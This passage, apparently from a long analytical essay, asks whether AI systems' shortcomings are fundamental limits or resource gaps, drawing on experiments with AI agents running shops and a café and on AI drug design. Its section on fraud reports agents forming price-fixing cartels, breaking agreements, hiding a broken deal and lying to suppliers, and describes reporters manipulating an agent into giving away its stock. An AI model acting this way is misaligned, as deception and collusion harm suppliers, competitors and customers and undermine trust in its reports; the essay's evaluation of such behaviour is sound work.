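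Nesov's position does not fit neatly under either verdict. If the missing piece is a method, more compute alone won't supply it, but if that method runs on existing models, calling the result a new kind of system seems strained. The tester has to settle this using the earlier decision about which changes make a system a new kind. One reasonable rule is to count the gap as a resource gap if a developer could close it by running existing training methods on each customer's data, say every night, at a cost below the ceiling. If closing the gap takes an algorithm that nobody has yet made work on a large model, today's systems have a fundamental limit under the test, even though the eventual fix may be cheap and the limit may be temporary.

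Brockman's picture of progress raises the same difficulty. Brockman told Stratechery that progress looks exponential from a distance but consists of "paradigm shifts" up close, and that memory may go through these shifts too. If one of them gives models lasting memory, the system will have changed even though progress looked like a smooth curve.

### Learning from few examples

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", makes the fullest case against current systems on grounds of sample efficiency. It argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, so no collection of slowly acquired skills amounts to it, however large.

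Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

Under the test's definitions, though, this was mostly a resource gap, and DeepMind closed it with self-play, which requires compute but no new human games. The essay's better point is that opponents adapt. Some strong players have suggested that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred players at its level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar might win a best-of-five match in one sitting but lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month. If "playing StarCraft" includes coping with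 new strategies, a fixed program has only part of the skill, and the same is true of running any business with competitors.

However, AlphaStar is a poor basis for judging today's language models because it began with almost no knowledge. A teenager can learn to drive in under 100 hours partly because they have already spent 16 or more years learning how objects and people move. A fair comparison counts how many new examples a system needs, given what it already knows. By that measure, a trained model can sometimes do very well, as Astra did when it learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people usually needed. The essay's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field also no longer holds, because one has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

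Better methods can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) worked on the stage of training in which people choose between a model's answers. Developers usually collect a fixed set of choices and then train on it. The Google DeepMind team instead updated the model as the choices came in, and used its uncertainty about people's preferences to select the comparisons they expected to be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method did as well as the usual one did with 200,000.

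That is a tenfold improvement with the same family of language models. Asghari and colleagues also expect a million choices under the new method to match a billion under the old one, but this thousandfold improvement is an extrapolation. For it to hold, a fiftyfold increase in choices under the new method must help as much as a 5,000-fold increase under the old one. Learning which answers people prefer may also be easier than learning a new profession. Still, the measured result shows that poor sample efficiency is partly due to the training method and is not a fixed property of language models.

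Children learn to talk from far less language than the billions or trillions of tokens used to train large models, and some of this difference may come from the quality of the data. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained small language models on recordings from individual families to see how much the results varied between homes and which features of the speech made it good for learning. If children's input is unusually instructive, better data would close part of the gap. If a model given the same language input as a child still learns much less, the difference must lie in the learner, or in what children gain from seeing and touching things.

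Under the test, Joscha Bach's objection to models that need the whole Internet has force only where the data run out.

### Whether scale can substitute for missing abilities

Nesov has argued that scale, together with other advantages of AI, can plausibly make up for many missing faculties, and that developers will be able to keep scaling until the 2030s. For example, models could take over their own training. Reinforcement learning has been very effective on tasks with checkable answers. Given an unfamiliar job, a model could write practice tasks, attempt them thousands of times and train on the results. It would still learn slowly from each attempt, but with enough compute it could generate the experience it lacked.

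Sutton and Javed think that relying on such synthetic data is "a big mistake", because no simulator is as complex as the world. How much this matters varies by subject. In mathematics, a computer can check proofs, so a system can get almost unlimited practice that is as good as the real thing. But a simulated customer behaves only as the underlying model predicts customers will, and if those predictions are wrong, the system will learn the wrong lessons no matter how many simulated sales it makes.

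Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the same post as Nesov, denies that scale brings language models closer to general intelligence. Ruthenis starts with a lookup table much like Block's and adds that a finite table only approximates general intelligence, and that the approximation rapidly gets worse as the table shrinks.

The next example is Cyc, a project to build AI by having experts enter common-sense rules by hand. Its staff hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it would begin to learn by itself. After about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, it had 30 million entries but still had not begun to do so. Ruthenis sees today's AI industry as the same project on a larger scale, with specialists supplying worked examples and training replacing the people who wrote the rules. Ruthenis thinks a language model the size of Jupiter could probably imitate general intelligence well enough to defeat humanity,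 but that nobody will build one.

This argument makes a structural claim and a quantitative one. The structural claim, that such a model would still not *be* a general intelligence, makes no difference to a test of what systems can do. The quantitative claim does matter to that test, because if adequate performance takes a computer the size of a planet, language models have a fundamental limit under any realistic ceiling on resources. Ruthenis does not estimate how fast performance improves with size, and says of a model costing a tenth of America's annual output, "Maybe, maybe not."

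Ruthenis expected current trends to fall short, partly after finding the 2025 models o3 and Opus 4.1 disappointing at mathematical research and coding. That expectation now looks wrong in mathematics, but mathematics is also where scale should work best as a substitute, because practice is so easy to get. Success there is weaker evidence about work in which practice is scarce. Cyc remains a useful warning because its number of entries grew exponentially for years, but this measured how much people put in rather than what Cyc could do.

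Scale also has a physical limit. The essay on frozen skills cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Methods that learn more from each attempt would reduce the electricity needed. Without them, a tester could not say that a system needing another increase of that size merely lacks resources.

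### When a difference in efficiency becomes a difference in kind

Suppose a person can learn to predict breakdowns in a type of machine from 100 past examples, while a model needs 10 million, making it 100,000 times less data-efficient. Whether this matters depends on how many breakdowns there are to learn from and how much each one costs.

A model might need data on 10 million breakdowns of a machine to learn what a person learns from 100. If the machine is a common computer part, sensors may record that many in a year. At a hundredth of a cent each, the model's data would cost $1,000, and the gap is harmless. At $1,000 each, the model's data would cost $10 billion and the person's $100,000. The gap then counts as a lack of resources only if the spending limit is very high.

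If the machine is a rare turbine with only 1,000 recorded breakdowns, the person has ten times the 100 they need, while the model has a ten-thousandth of the 10 million it needs. More compute can't add to those 1,000 cases, so the model has a fundamental limit at this task, although the same model with the same efficiency had only a resource gap at the other task. Waiting doesn't help either, because the turbine would go out of use long before the model had enough data. At one breakdown a day, a person would be ready in just over three months and the model in about 27,000 years.

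A large enough difference in efficiency is therefore a difference in kind for some tasks, but not as a general rule. Even for the rare turbine, a defender of the model could reasonably argue that it may already have learned from millions of breakdowns in other machines and may need only 500 new cases for this one, or that engineers may be able to simulate the turbine accurately. A tester can check both claims by training the model on some of the 1,000 cases and seeing how well it predicts the rest.

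A fixed ratio, even one of 100,000, is less serious than a ratio that grows with the difficulty of the task. Suppose that for every extra factor that affects breakdowns, a person needs ten more examples, but a model needs ten times as many. With two factors, the person needs 20 examples and the model needs 100; with seven, they need 70 and 10 million; with twelve, 120 and a trillion. Aaronson considers such growth a difference in kind, and no realistic increase in data would keep up with it.

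A single measurement can't distinguish the two cases. At seven factors, the model looks about 140,000 times less efficient than a person in either case. The tester should therefore measure how many examples the model and a person each need at several levels of difficulty, and check whether the ratio stays roughly the same.

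## Applying the test to running a company

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that could do, without supervision, what "ambitious human adults" do. The first example is founding and running new companies. Others include research and development, learning new skills, and using unfamiliar robots after very little practice. Byrnes thinks a current language model would "crash and burn" if asked to write a business plan, found the company and run it for years, and expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI that nobody has developed yet.

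This is a strict form of the demand, because the system has to do everything by itself for years. It does not require a billion dollars, though. Most ambitious adults who start companies start small ones, so a shop or café is a fair place to begin, and AI agents have now run several.

### The parts of the job

A shop's profit shows whether the whole job went well, but not which part went wrong. The tester should therefore set a standard for each part before the trial starts. For a small shop that runs for a year, the standards might look like this:

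| Part of the job | Possible standard |
|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Stocks goods that people buy for more than they cost |
| Selling | Attracts enough customers to cover rent and wages |
| Budgeting | Pays its bills and keeps enough cash for the next month |
| Hiring | Fills its shifts and deals fairly with poor work |
| Negotiating | Gets terms close to those an experienced buyer would get |
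| Resisting fraud | Checks claims before acting on them and refuses ruinous deals |
| Keeping a goal for months | Follows its own policies until it has a reason to change them |
| Answering for the result in law | Acts lawfully, with somebody liable if it does not |

The natural comparison for each row is an experienced shopkeeper with the same premises and budget. No one has yet made that comparison for any of the real businesses below, which limits what we can conclude from their losses.

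### The closest experiments

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, both simulated and real. In its main simulation, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of them dishonest. It also has to deal with failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent's context window holds only 69,000 tokens, so it needs notes and reminders to keep track of anything that no longer fits.

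In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea in a real office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop made up of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money over about a month. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase, when Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools and instructions. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

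Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco and started with $100,000. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that about $62,000 remained after about four months. Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000, and its AI had cost about $26,000. Good Morning America put the rent at around $7,500 a month, or about $30,000 over four months, so the shop would have lost money even if the AI had been free.

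The other agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and manages a café in Stockholm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, so set-up costs do not explain the later results.

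### Too little memory, or poor tools

Some of Mona's mistakes seem to come from a shortage of memory. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgets earlier orders once they fall out of its context window. If so, the problem is a lack of resources, and requiring Mona to read a stock list before every order should fix it.

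But memory does not explain all of the bad orders. In the first week of inventory, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona proposed using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona may have forgotten what equipment the café had, but forgetting does not explain the tomato order, because canned tomatoes are unsuitable for fresh sandwiches in any café.

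Luna had a similar lapse over staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written. Luna could evidently write a sensible policy, but either the policy was missing from its notes or Luna did not look for it. A tester could separate these explanations by showing Luna the policy whenever a staffing question came up. If Luna then applied it consistently, the failure lay in finding the right note at the right time, the same weakness that the continual learning experiments found.

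Memory is a weaker explanation for what happened when Anthropic lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Claudius also offered to buy stun guns and agreed to replace its AI chief executive with a journalist. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, Anthropic said that a full context window might have caused the failures. That is possible, but the reporters were also trying hard to break the system. To find out whether the full window mattered, someone would have to repeat the same tricks on Claudius with a nearly empty one.

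The case for better tools is stronger. In the second phase in Anthropic's offices, Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, and it had software to keep track of customers, orders and suppliers. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. These are fair additions to a harness, because a rule to check the cost still leaves Claudius to decide which products to sell and what to charge. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the shop's recovery.

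Andon Labs could run a cleaner experiment in the simulation by giving the same model context windows of 69,000, 200,000 and a million tokens and comparing the final balances. If the balances rose steadily with window size, that would support the memory explanation, while similar balances at all three sizes would count against it, at least for vending machines.

### Judgement that improves across models

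The first Claudius made many mistakes that had little to do with memory. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it free. It also gave Anthropic employees 25% off, even though they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

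Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please. Other agents had the same trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, let a customer prepay at happy-hour prices for goods to be chosen later, in effect borrowing from the customer on terrible terms.

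Adding a second agent as chief executive seems to have helped less than the newer models and tools. The agent, Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so its approval added little.

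The simulation gives better evidence of progress, because the job stays the same while the models change. On a leaderboard from the spring of 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had averaged $5,478 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had averaged $7,204. Claude Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported on 3 August, a month before the release of GPT-6 Astra. (TechRepublic attributes the record to a version with competing agents, but TechFeed attributes it to the solo version.)

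Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called that model a step back in performance. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, or $206 a day for 302 days. Opus 5 reached only about 18% of that figure, though the figure is a calculation and not a person's actual score. Agents pay $100 for every million tokens they write, so a run of 60 to 100 million tokens would cost $6,000 to $10,000. Even if Opus 5 paid all of that and a human player paid nothing, more than $40,000 of the difference would remain.

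Top scores have risen by about $700 a month. At that rate, models would need a little over six years to reach $63,000, but this projection is only a guess because methods and budgets keep changing. It is more useful to know that the same kind of system keeps getting better at the same job. If the tester is judging every model that developers can build with present methods, poor pricing and bargaining look like the result of a resource gap that is closing. However, the scores of Claude Sonnet 3.7's successors are not evidence that Sonnet 3.7 itself could have improved.

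Tests of individual office tasks also show improvement. eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark from Zapier, compared with 28.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra needed an average of 24 turns for tasks from GDPval, a collection of work from 44 occupations, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though fewer turns do not necessarily mean better work.

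A harder collection, ALE, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions that involve no physical work. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* gives overall pass rates of 24% for GPT-5.5 and 22% for Claude Fable 5, and reports that every leading agent scored zero on the hardest tier. That zero is as hard to interpret as the early scores on ARC-AGI-3. Even passing every task wouldn't show that an agent could decide what work is worth doing, as a founder must, because someone else chose the tasks.

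### Fraud and broken promises

In its second phase, Claudius was better at honest trade than at dealing with people who wanted to trick it. An engineer proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive.

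People had to step in each time. Luna may be harder to fool. A visitor tried and failed to get it to reveal its profit margins or lower the price of a $75 hoodie, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). That is encouraging, but one visitor on one afternoon is a much easier test than an office full of people with months to experiment.

Cheating by the agents themselves has not shown the same improvement. Futurism reported that in a version of the simulation where several agents sell at one location, a Claude model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it steered its competitors to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs found deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and in Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often, and Andon Labs found no deception by it. Andon Labs' later *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*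 (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the earlier models.

NeuronFeed reports price-fixing in 9 of 12 runs for Fable 5 and 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With samples this small, two models equally prone to price-fixing would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Opus 5, the model with the record balance, broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't say so for a week. It also lied to suppliers about rival offers and ignored complaints from customers who were due refunds.

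Of all the failures in these experiments, this one comes closest to persisting as models grow more capable. It also affects the verdict, because an agent whose record balance depended on broken agreements does not pass if the standard requires it to keep its commitments and obey competition law.

It is still too early to call the failure fundamental. Opus 4.8 belongs to the same family of models and behaved much better, so training can change this behaviour. Opus 4.8 also earned less, and nobody knows whether honesty was the reason. Perhaps the agents cheat because they are told to maximise their balance in what they take to be a game. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubts that this is reassuring, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. A tester could warn the agent that breaking an agreement will disqualify the run, then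 measure how much the honest runs earn.

### What nobody can classify yet

Luna's lack of customers is harder to explain than Mona's gloves. Axel Backlund, the other founder of Andon Labs, told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of the basic tasks of running a shop, such as buying stock, setting reasonable prices and finding staff, but that "something more strategic" might be missing. Luna may have every ability it needs but fail to combine them over a long period. Or the list may leave out the task that matters, working out what sort of shop people in that neighbourhood would want.

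Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an SFGate reporter who visited in September found paperbacks, board games and soap dispensers, and nobody else in the shop. Some of Luna's prices were unreasonable, such as $48 for a book with a $25 sticker underneath. Thirteen days after starting, Luna had written in *On Running a Real Business* that curiosity about an AI shopkeeper would bring people in once and that quality would have to bring them back. Like Claudius with its discounts, Luna stated the right policy but did not manage to follow it.

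To find the weak part, Andon Labs could let an experienced buyer choose the stock for three months and leave everything else to Luna. If sales rose, Luna's choice of products was at fault. If sales did not rise, the location might be poor, and an experienced shopkeeper might have lost money there too.

It is also unclear why Luna had failed to get permits for an awning and a shop sign. Felix Carson, who works there, said that a human manager would have gotten them long ago. Mona obtained permits for outdoor seating in Stockholm and arranged the café's electricity and internet, so such agents can handle at least some paperwork. San Francisco's rules may be harder to satisfy, Luna may lack some form of access, or it may not follow things up.

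Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks Carson to remove it. A tester looking for a fundamental limit should look for repeated mistakes like this. But a one-line note about the cover might stop the mistake, in which case the cause was only a gap in memory.

It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Luna's original plan had no price tags and required customers to ask for each price by telephone, but the staff overruled it. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, and told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI worked through a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. If Carson's judgement keeps the shop open, the shop's sales overstate Luna's ability. Replacing him for a month with someone who followed Luna's instructions exactly would show how much they overstate it.

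### How much one company can prove

A defender of AI can fairly object that companies fail for many reasons besides a lack of intelligence, such as rising rents and new competitors, and that plenty of capable founders go bankrupt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported Petersson's argument that a person could hardly do better than the AI with the office vending machine. If he is right, a small profit there is weak evidence of the AI's limits, because no one could earn much more from that business.

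The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose 10% of experienced founders reach some target, and a tester wants to know whether an AI does so 20% of the time. One success is only twice as likely at a 20% rate as at a 10% rate, and the chance of one failure is similar at both (80% and 90%). Ten companies are still too few, because all ten would fail 35% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 11% of the time if it were 20%.

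A reasonable trial needs about 78 companies, with 13 successes as the pass mark. An AI with a true success rate of 10% would reach 13 by luck less than 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would reach it 81% of the time. If the tester also has to measure human founders' success rate, the trial needs about 200 companies run by AI and another 200 run by people. At Luna's starting budget, 78 shops would cost $7.8 million. They would also have to be in different places or trades, because 78 gift shops in San Francisco would compete for the same customers.

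In September, Andon Labs released an early version of Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents. This could eventually supply enough companies, if somebody counts all of them from the start. If only the successes make the news, even an AI with a very low success rate will appear to do well.

Judging individual decisions is a cheaper way to get a large sample. A single shop may place hundreds of orders in a year, quote thousands of prices and meet dozens of people who want something for nothing. The tester can compare each decision with what an experienced shopkeeper would have done. This removes much of the luck, since a recession can ruin a well-run café but cannot make it order eggs it has no way to cook. However, good daily decisions do not make a good company if the idea behind it was bad, and each company has only one or two such ideas to judge.

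### Law, trust and liability

The other objection is that no AI can run a company, however able, because the law does not treat it as a person. In all the experiments, people work around this. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease on Luna's shop, and the people who take orders from the agents are legally employees of Andon Labs, according to Lichtenberg. In the office shop, Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and could not pay for an order until a person had checked it.

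Legal status by itself does not belong in a test of ability. If it did, every AI would fail until a legislature changed the law, and the same systems could then pass without any improvement. People face such barriers too. A gifted twelve-year-old cannot be a company director in most countries, and nobody takes this as a measure of the child's intelligence. Under the test's definitions, permission to sign is a form of access, so the tester can provide a person who signs whatever the agent decides to sign.

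Acting lawfully, by contrast, takes knowledge and judgement. Claudius would have broken the law on onion contracts and the minimum wage even if it had been a legal person. Human managers make such mistakes too, but a competent one knows when to ask a lawyer. An agent can also do this within its budget, so these failures should count against it.

Liability is the difficult case. Suppliers and employees trust a chief executive partly because they can sue one who cheats them, and courts can fine or imprison one who commits fraud. An AI agent has no property or career to lose. Someone could argue that being accountable for the result is part of the job, so an AI that cannot be held accountable is not doing all of it.

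The usual reply is that the company deploying the agent can accept liability for it, as employers already do for much of what their staff do. This works only while the company is willing, and a director who signs whatever the agent decides takes a serious risk if the agent fixes prices in a third of its simulations. A cautious director will start reading the contracts, then amending them, and soon a person will be running the company again. In that case, the barrier comes from the agent's unreliability and should count against the agent.

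A refusal to deal with an AI also counts as evidence about it only when the AI's own conduct is the reason. A baker who stops supplying Mona after a series of muddled orders meets that condition, but a bank that refuses an account because its forms require a passport does not. Willison objects that these experiments burden outsiders, and a fair standard would include the time that suppliers and officials lose to an agent's mistakes. It should also discount sales to customers who come only because an AI runs the place, since those sales don't reflect the agent's skill.

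The tester can appoint a person to sign documents and accept liability, and ask that person to record every decision they refuse to approve. The tester counts a refusal as a lack of access if the person refused because the law requires a human to make the decision, and as a failure by the agent if they refused because the decision was reckless or illegal. An agent with many such failures has not shown that it can run the company.

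## Applying the test to developing medicines

Developing a medicine takes fewer decisions than running a shop, but after many of them the developer has to wait for cells, animals or patients to respond. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* states that the process often takes more than 10 years and costs over $2 billion. A cleverer developer could speed up some stages much more than others.

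| Stage | What the developer does | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Finds a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that helps drive the disease | Reasoning, checked by experiments |
| Designing a drug | Finds a compound that acts on the target and is practical to make and take | Reasoning and laboratory work |
| Preclinical testing | Tries the compound in cells and animals | Laboratory work |
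| Phase 1 | Checks safety and dosing, usually in healthy volunteers | Months with volunteers |
| Phase 2 | Looks for signs of benefit in a small group of patients | Time in patients |
| Phase 3 | Compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment in a large group | Time in patients, often a year or more for each |
| Approval | Submits the evidence to a regulator | Documents and the regulator's time |

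Reasoning also helps at the later stages, since a badly designed trial can waste years, but it can't make a patient's disease progress faster.

### An AI-designed drug in patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live only three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the main trial. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used one set of AI tools to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a compound that blocks it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the software generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with one part of the protein, and added a water-repelling piece to fill a deep pocket.

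*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months and then tested the drug in 78 healthy people. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers the next trial, in which 71 patients received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

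*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review from April 2026, calls this a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but the published intervals make that doubtful. The groups differ by about 119 ml, and combining their intervals gives a range for the difference from slightly below zero to about 245 ml, which just includes no effect. The highest dose was also the best of three, and the best of three small groups tends to look better than it is.

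The safety results are equally hard to interpret. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports that none of the events in those seven patients were related to the treatment, but with 18 patients a real difference in risk would be easy to miss.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July. The trial should enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. The company announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. Even if every patient had started that day, the last measurements would come in September 2027. Carol Satler, who oversees Insilico's clinical development in this area, told Respiratory Therapy that the trial will show whether the earlier signal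 can "translate into clinically meaningful benefit".

Other drugs for IPF show why this question has to be tested in patients. AJMC (2025) reported that a phase 3 trial of nerandomilast followed 1,177 people for a year and found that the drug slowed the loss of lung function. In October, *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) described a trial of admilparant that enrolled about 1,255 people and tested two doses. The lower dose beat the placebo, but the higher one did not reach statistical significance. A developer who assumed that more of an effective drug would work better would have taken the wrong dose forward.

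Published success rates suggest that AI has so far made discovery faster without making it much more accurate. AJMC reported in June 2025 that, according to Insilico's chief executive, Zhavoronkov, and colleagues, AI-discovered drugs had generally failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. None had passed phase 3 at that time. However, drugs in phase 2 were discovered with software that is now several years old, so these rates may understate what current systems can do. Nobody will know until those systems' drugs have gone through trials.

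### What general models have done

Rentosertib is evidence of what specialised software can do, but such software is no more general than a chess program. *AI for Biologists* (2026) gives similar examples. Geneformer, a model trained on biological data, simulated deleting genes to suggest targets for treating cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and experiments later supported those targets. These successes don't show that a general system can develop a medicine, though a general system could use these programs as tools.

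In November 2026, OpenAI tried some of this work with general language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates. The company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). It adds that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but that figure comes from a separate experiment, so the comparison is loose.

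A hit rate of 11% is workable because a laboratory can test which proteins bind and discard the rest. At that rate, 20 independent designs give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Some targets are much harder. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 35 hits, with 18 for one target, IL-17A, and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, the hardest had a hit rate of about 1.6%, and a 90% chance of success would require nearly 150 designs. That is still a resource gap, provided that the ceiling covers the cost of the laboratory tests.

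It is harder to determine how much of the success is due to GPT-6.2. OpenAI could test this by keeping the specialised models and giving them shapes drawn by the older GPT-5.6. If about 11% of those designs also bound, most of the success would be due to the specialised models.

In a second experiment, the models rewrote parts of proteins that already bound their targets. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 bound, and 179 of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies still bound. These rates are around 70%, presumably because it is easier to start from a working protein.

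An unreleased OpenAI model did better than GPT-6.2 on most of the computer tests. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given feature, 43.7% of the unreleased model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. A tester judging GPT-6.2 can't count the stronger model's score. oaoage notes that memorised examples may also have affected some of the benchmarks, and that researchers still have to test the proteins' specificity, stability, biological activity and safety.

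Building specialised skills directly into a general model can weaken its other abilities. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, trained a version of the language model Qwen to produce protein structures. Its accuracy on 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, which engineers can partly remedy, so it is weak evidence of a fundamental limit. A general system can also avoid the problem by using a separate program for the specialised task.

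A general system that uses such programs as tools still has to decide which disease and target to pursue, which results to believe and when to abandon a drug. No general model was in charge of those decisions in the OpenAI experiments or Insilico's trials.

### How much time faster discovery saves

If a process takes T years and AI shortens one stage from d years to a, the process becomes T / (T − d + a) times as fast. The *TechBio 3.0* review reports that it usually takes three to five years to go from identifying a target to naming a preclinical candidate, so d can be four. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine reports its own average as 13 months, counted from the start of a project. The table applies these figures to processes of 10 and 12 years, since the usual total is "more than 10" years.

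| Time to a preclinical candidate | Total, if normally 10 years | Total, if normally 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years (conventional) | 10 years | 12 years |
| 18 months (rentosertib) | 7.5 years (1.3 times as fast) | 9.5 years (1.3 times) |
| 13 months (Insilico's average) | 7.1 years (1.4 times) | 9.1 years (1.3 times) |
| No time at all | 6 years (1.7 times) | 8 years (1.5 times) |

Even if discovery were instant, developing a medicine would still take six to eight years. Insilico's figures are self-reported, and the April review advises caution about them. If they are right, specialised AI has already saved most of the time that can be saved at this stage, and unlimited compute could save at most another 13 months.

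The calculation concerns how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. A system that ran 100 programmes side by side could deliver 100 times as many drugs, if it had enough money and patients, but the first would arrive no sooner. Choosing better candidates would also help, since doubling the share that succeed would halve the number of programmes needed for each approved drug.

### Amodei's bottlenecks and Brockman's forecast

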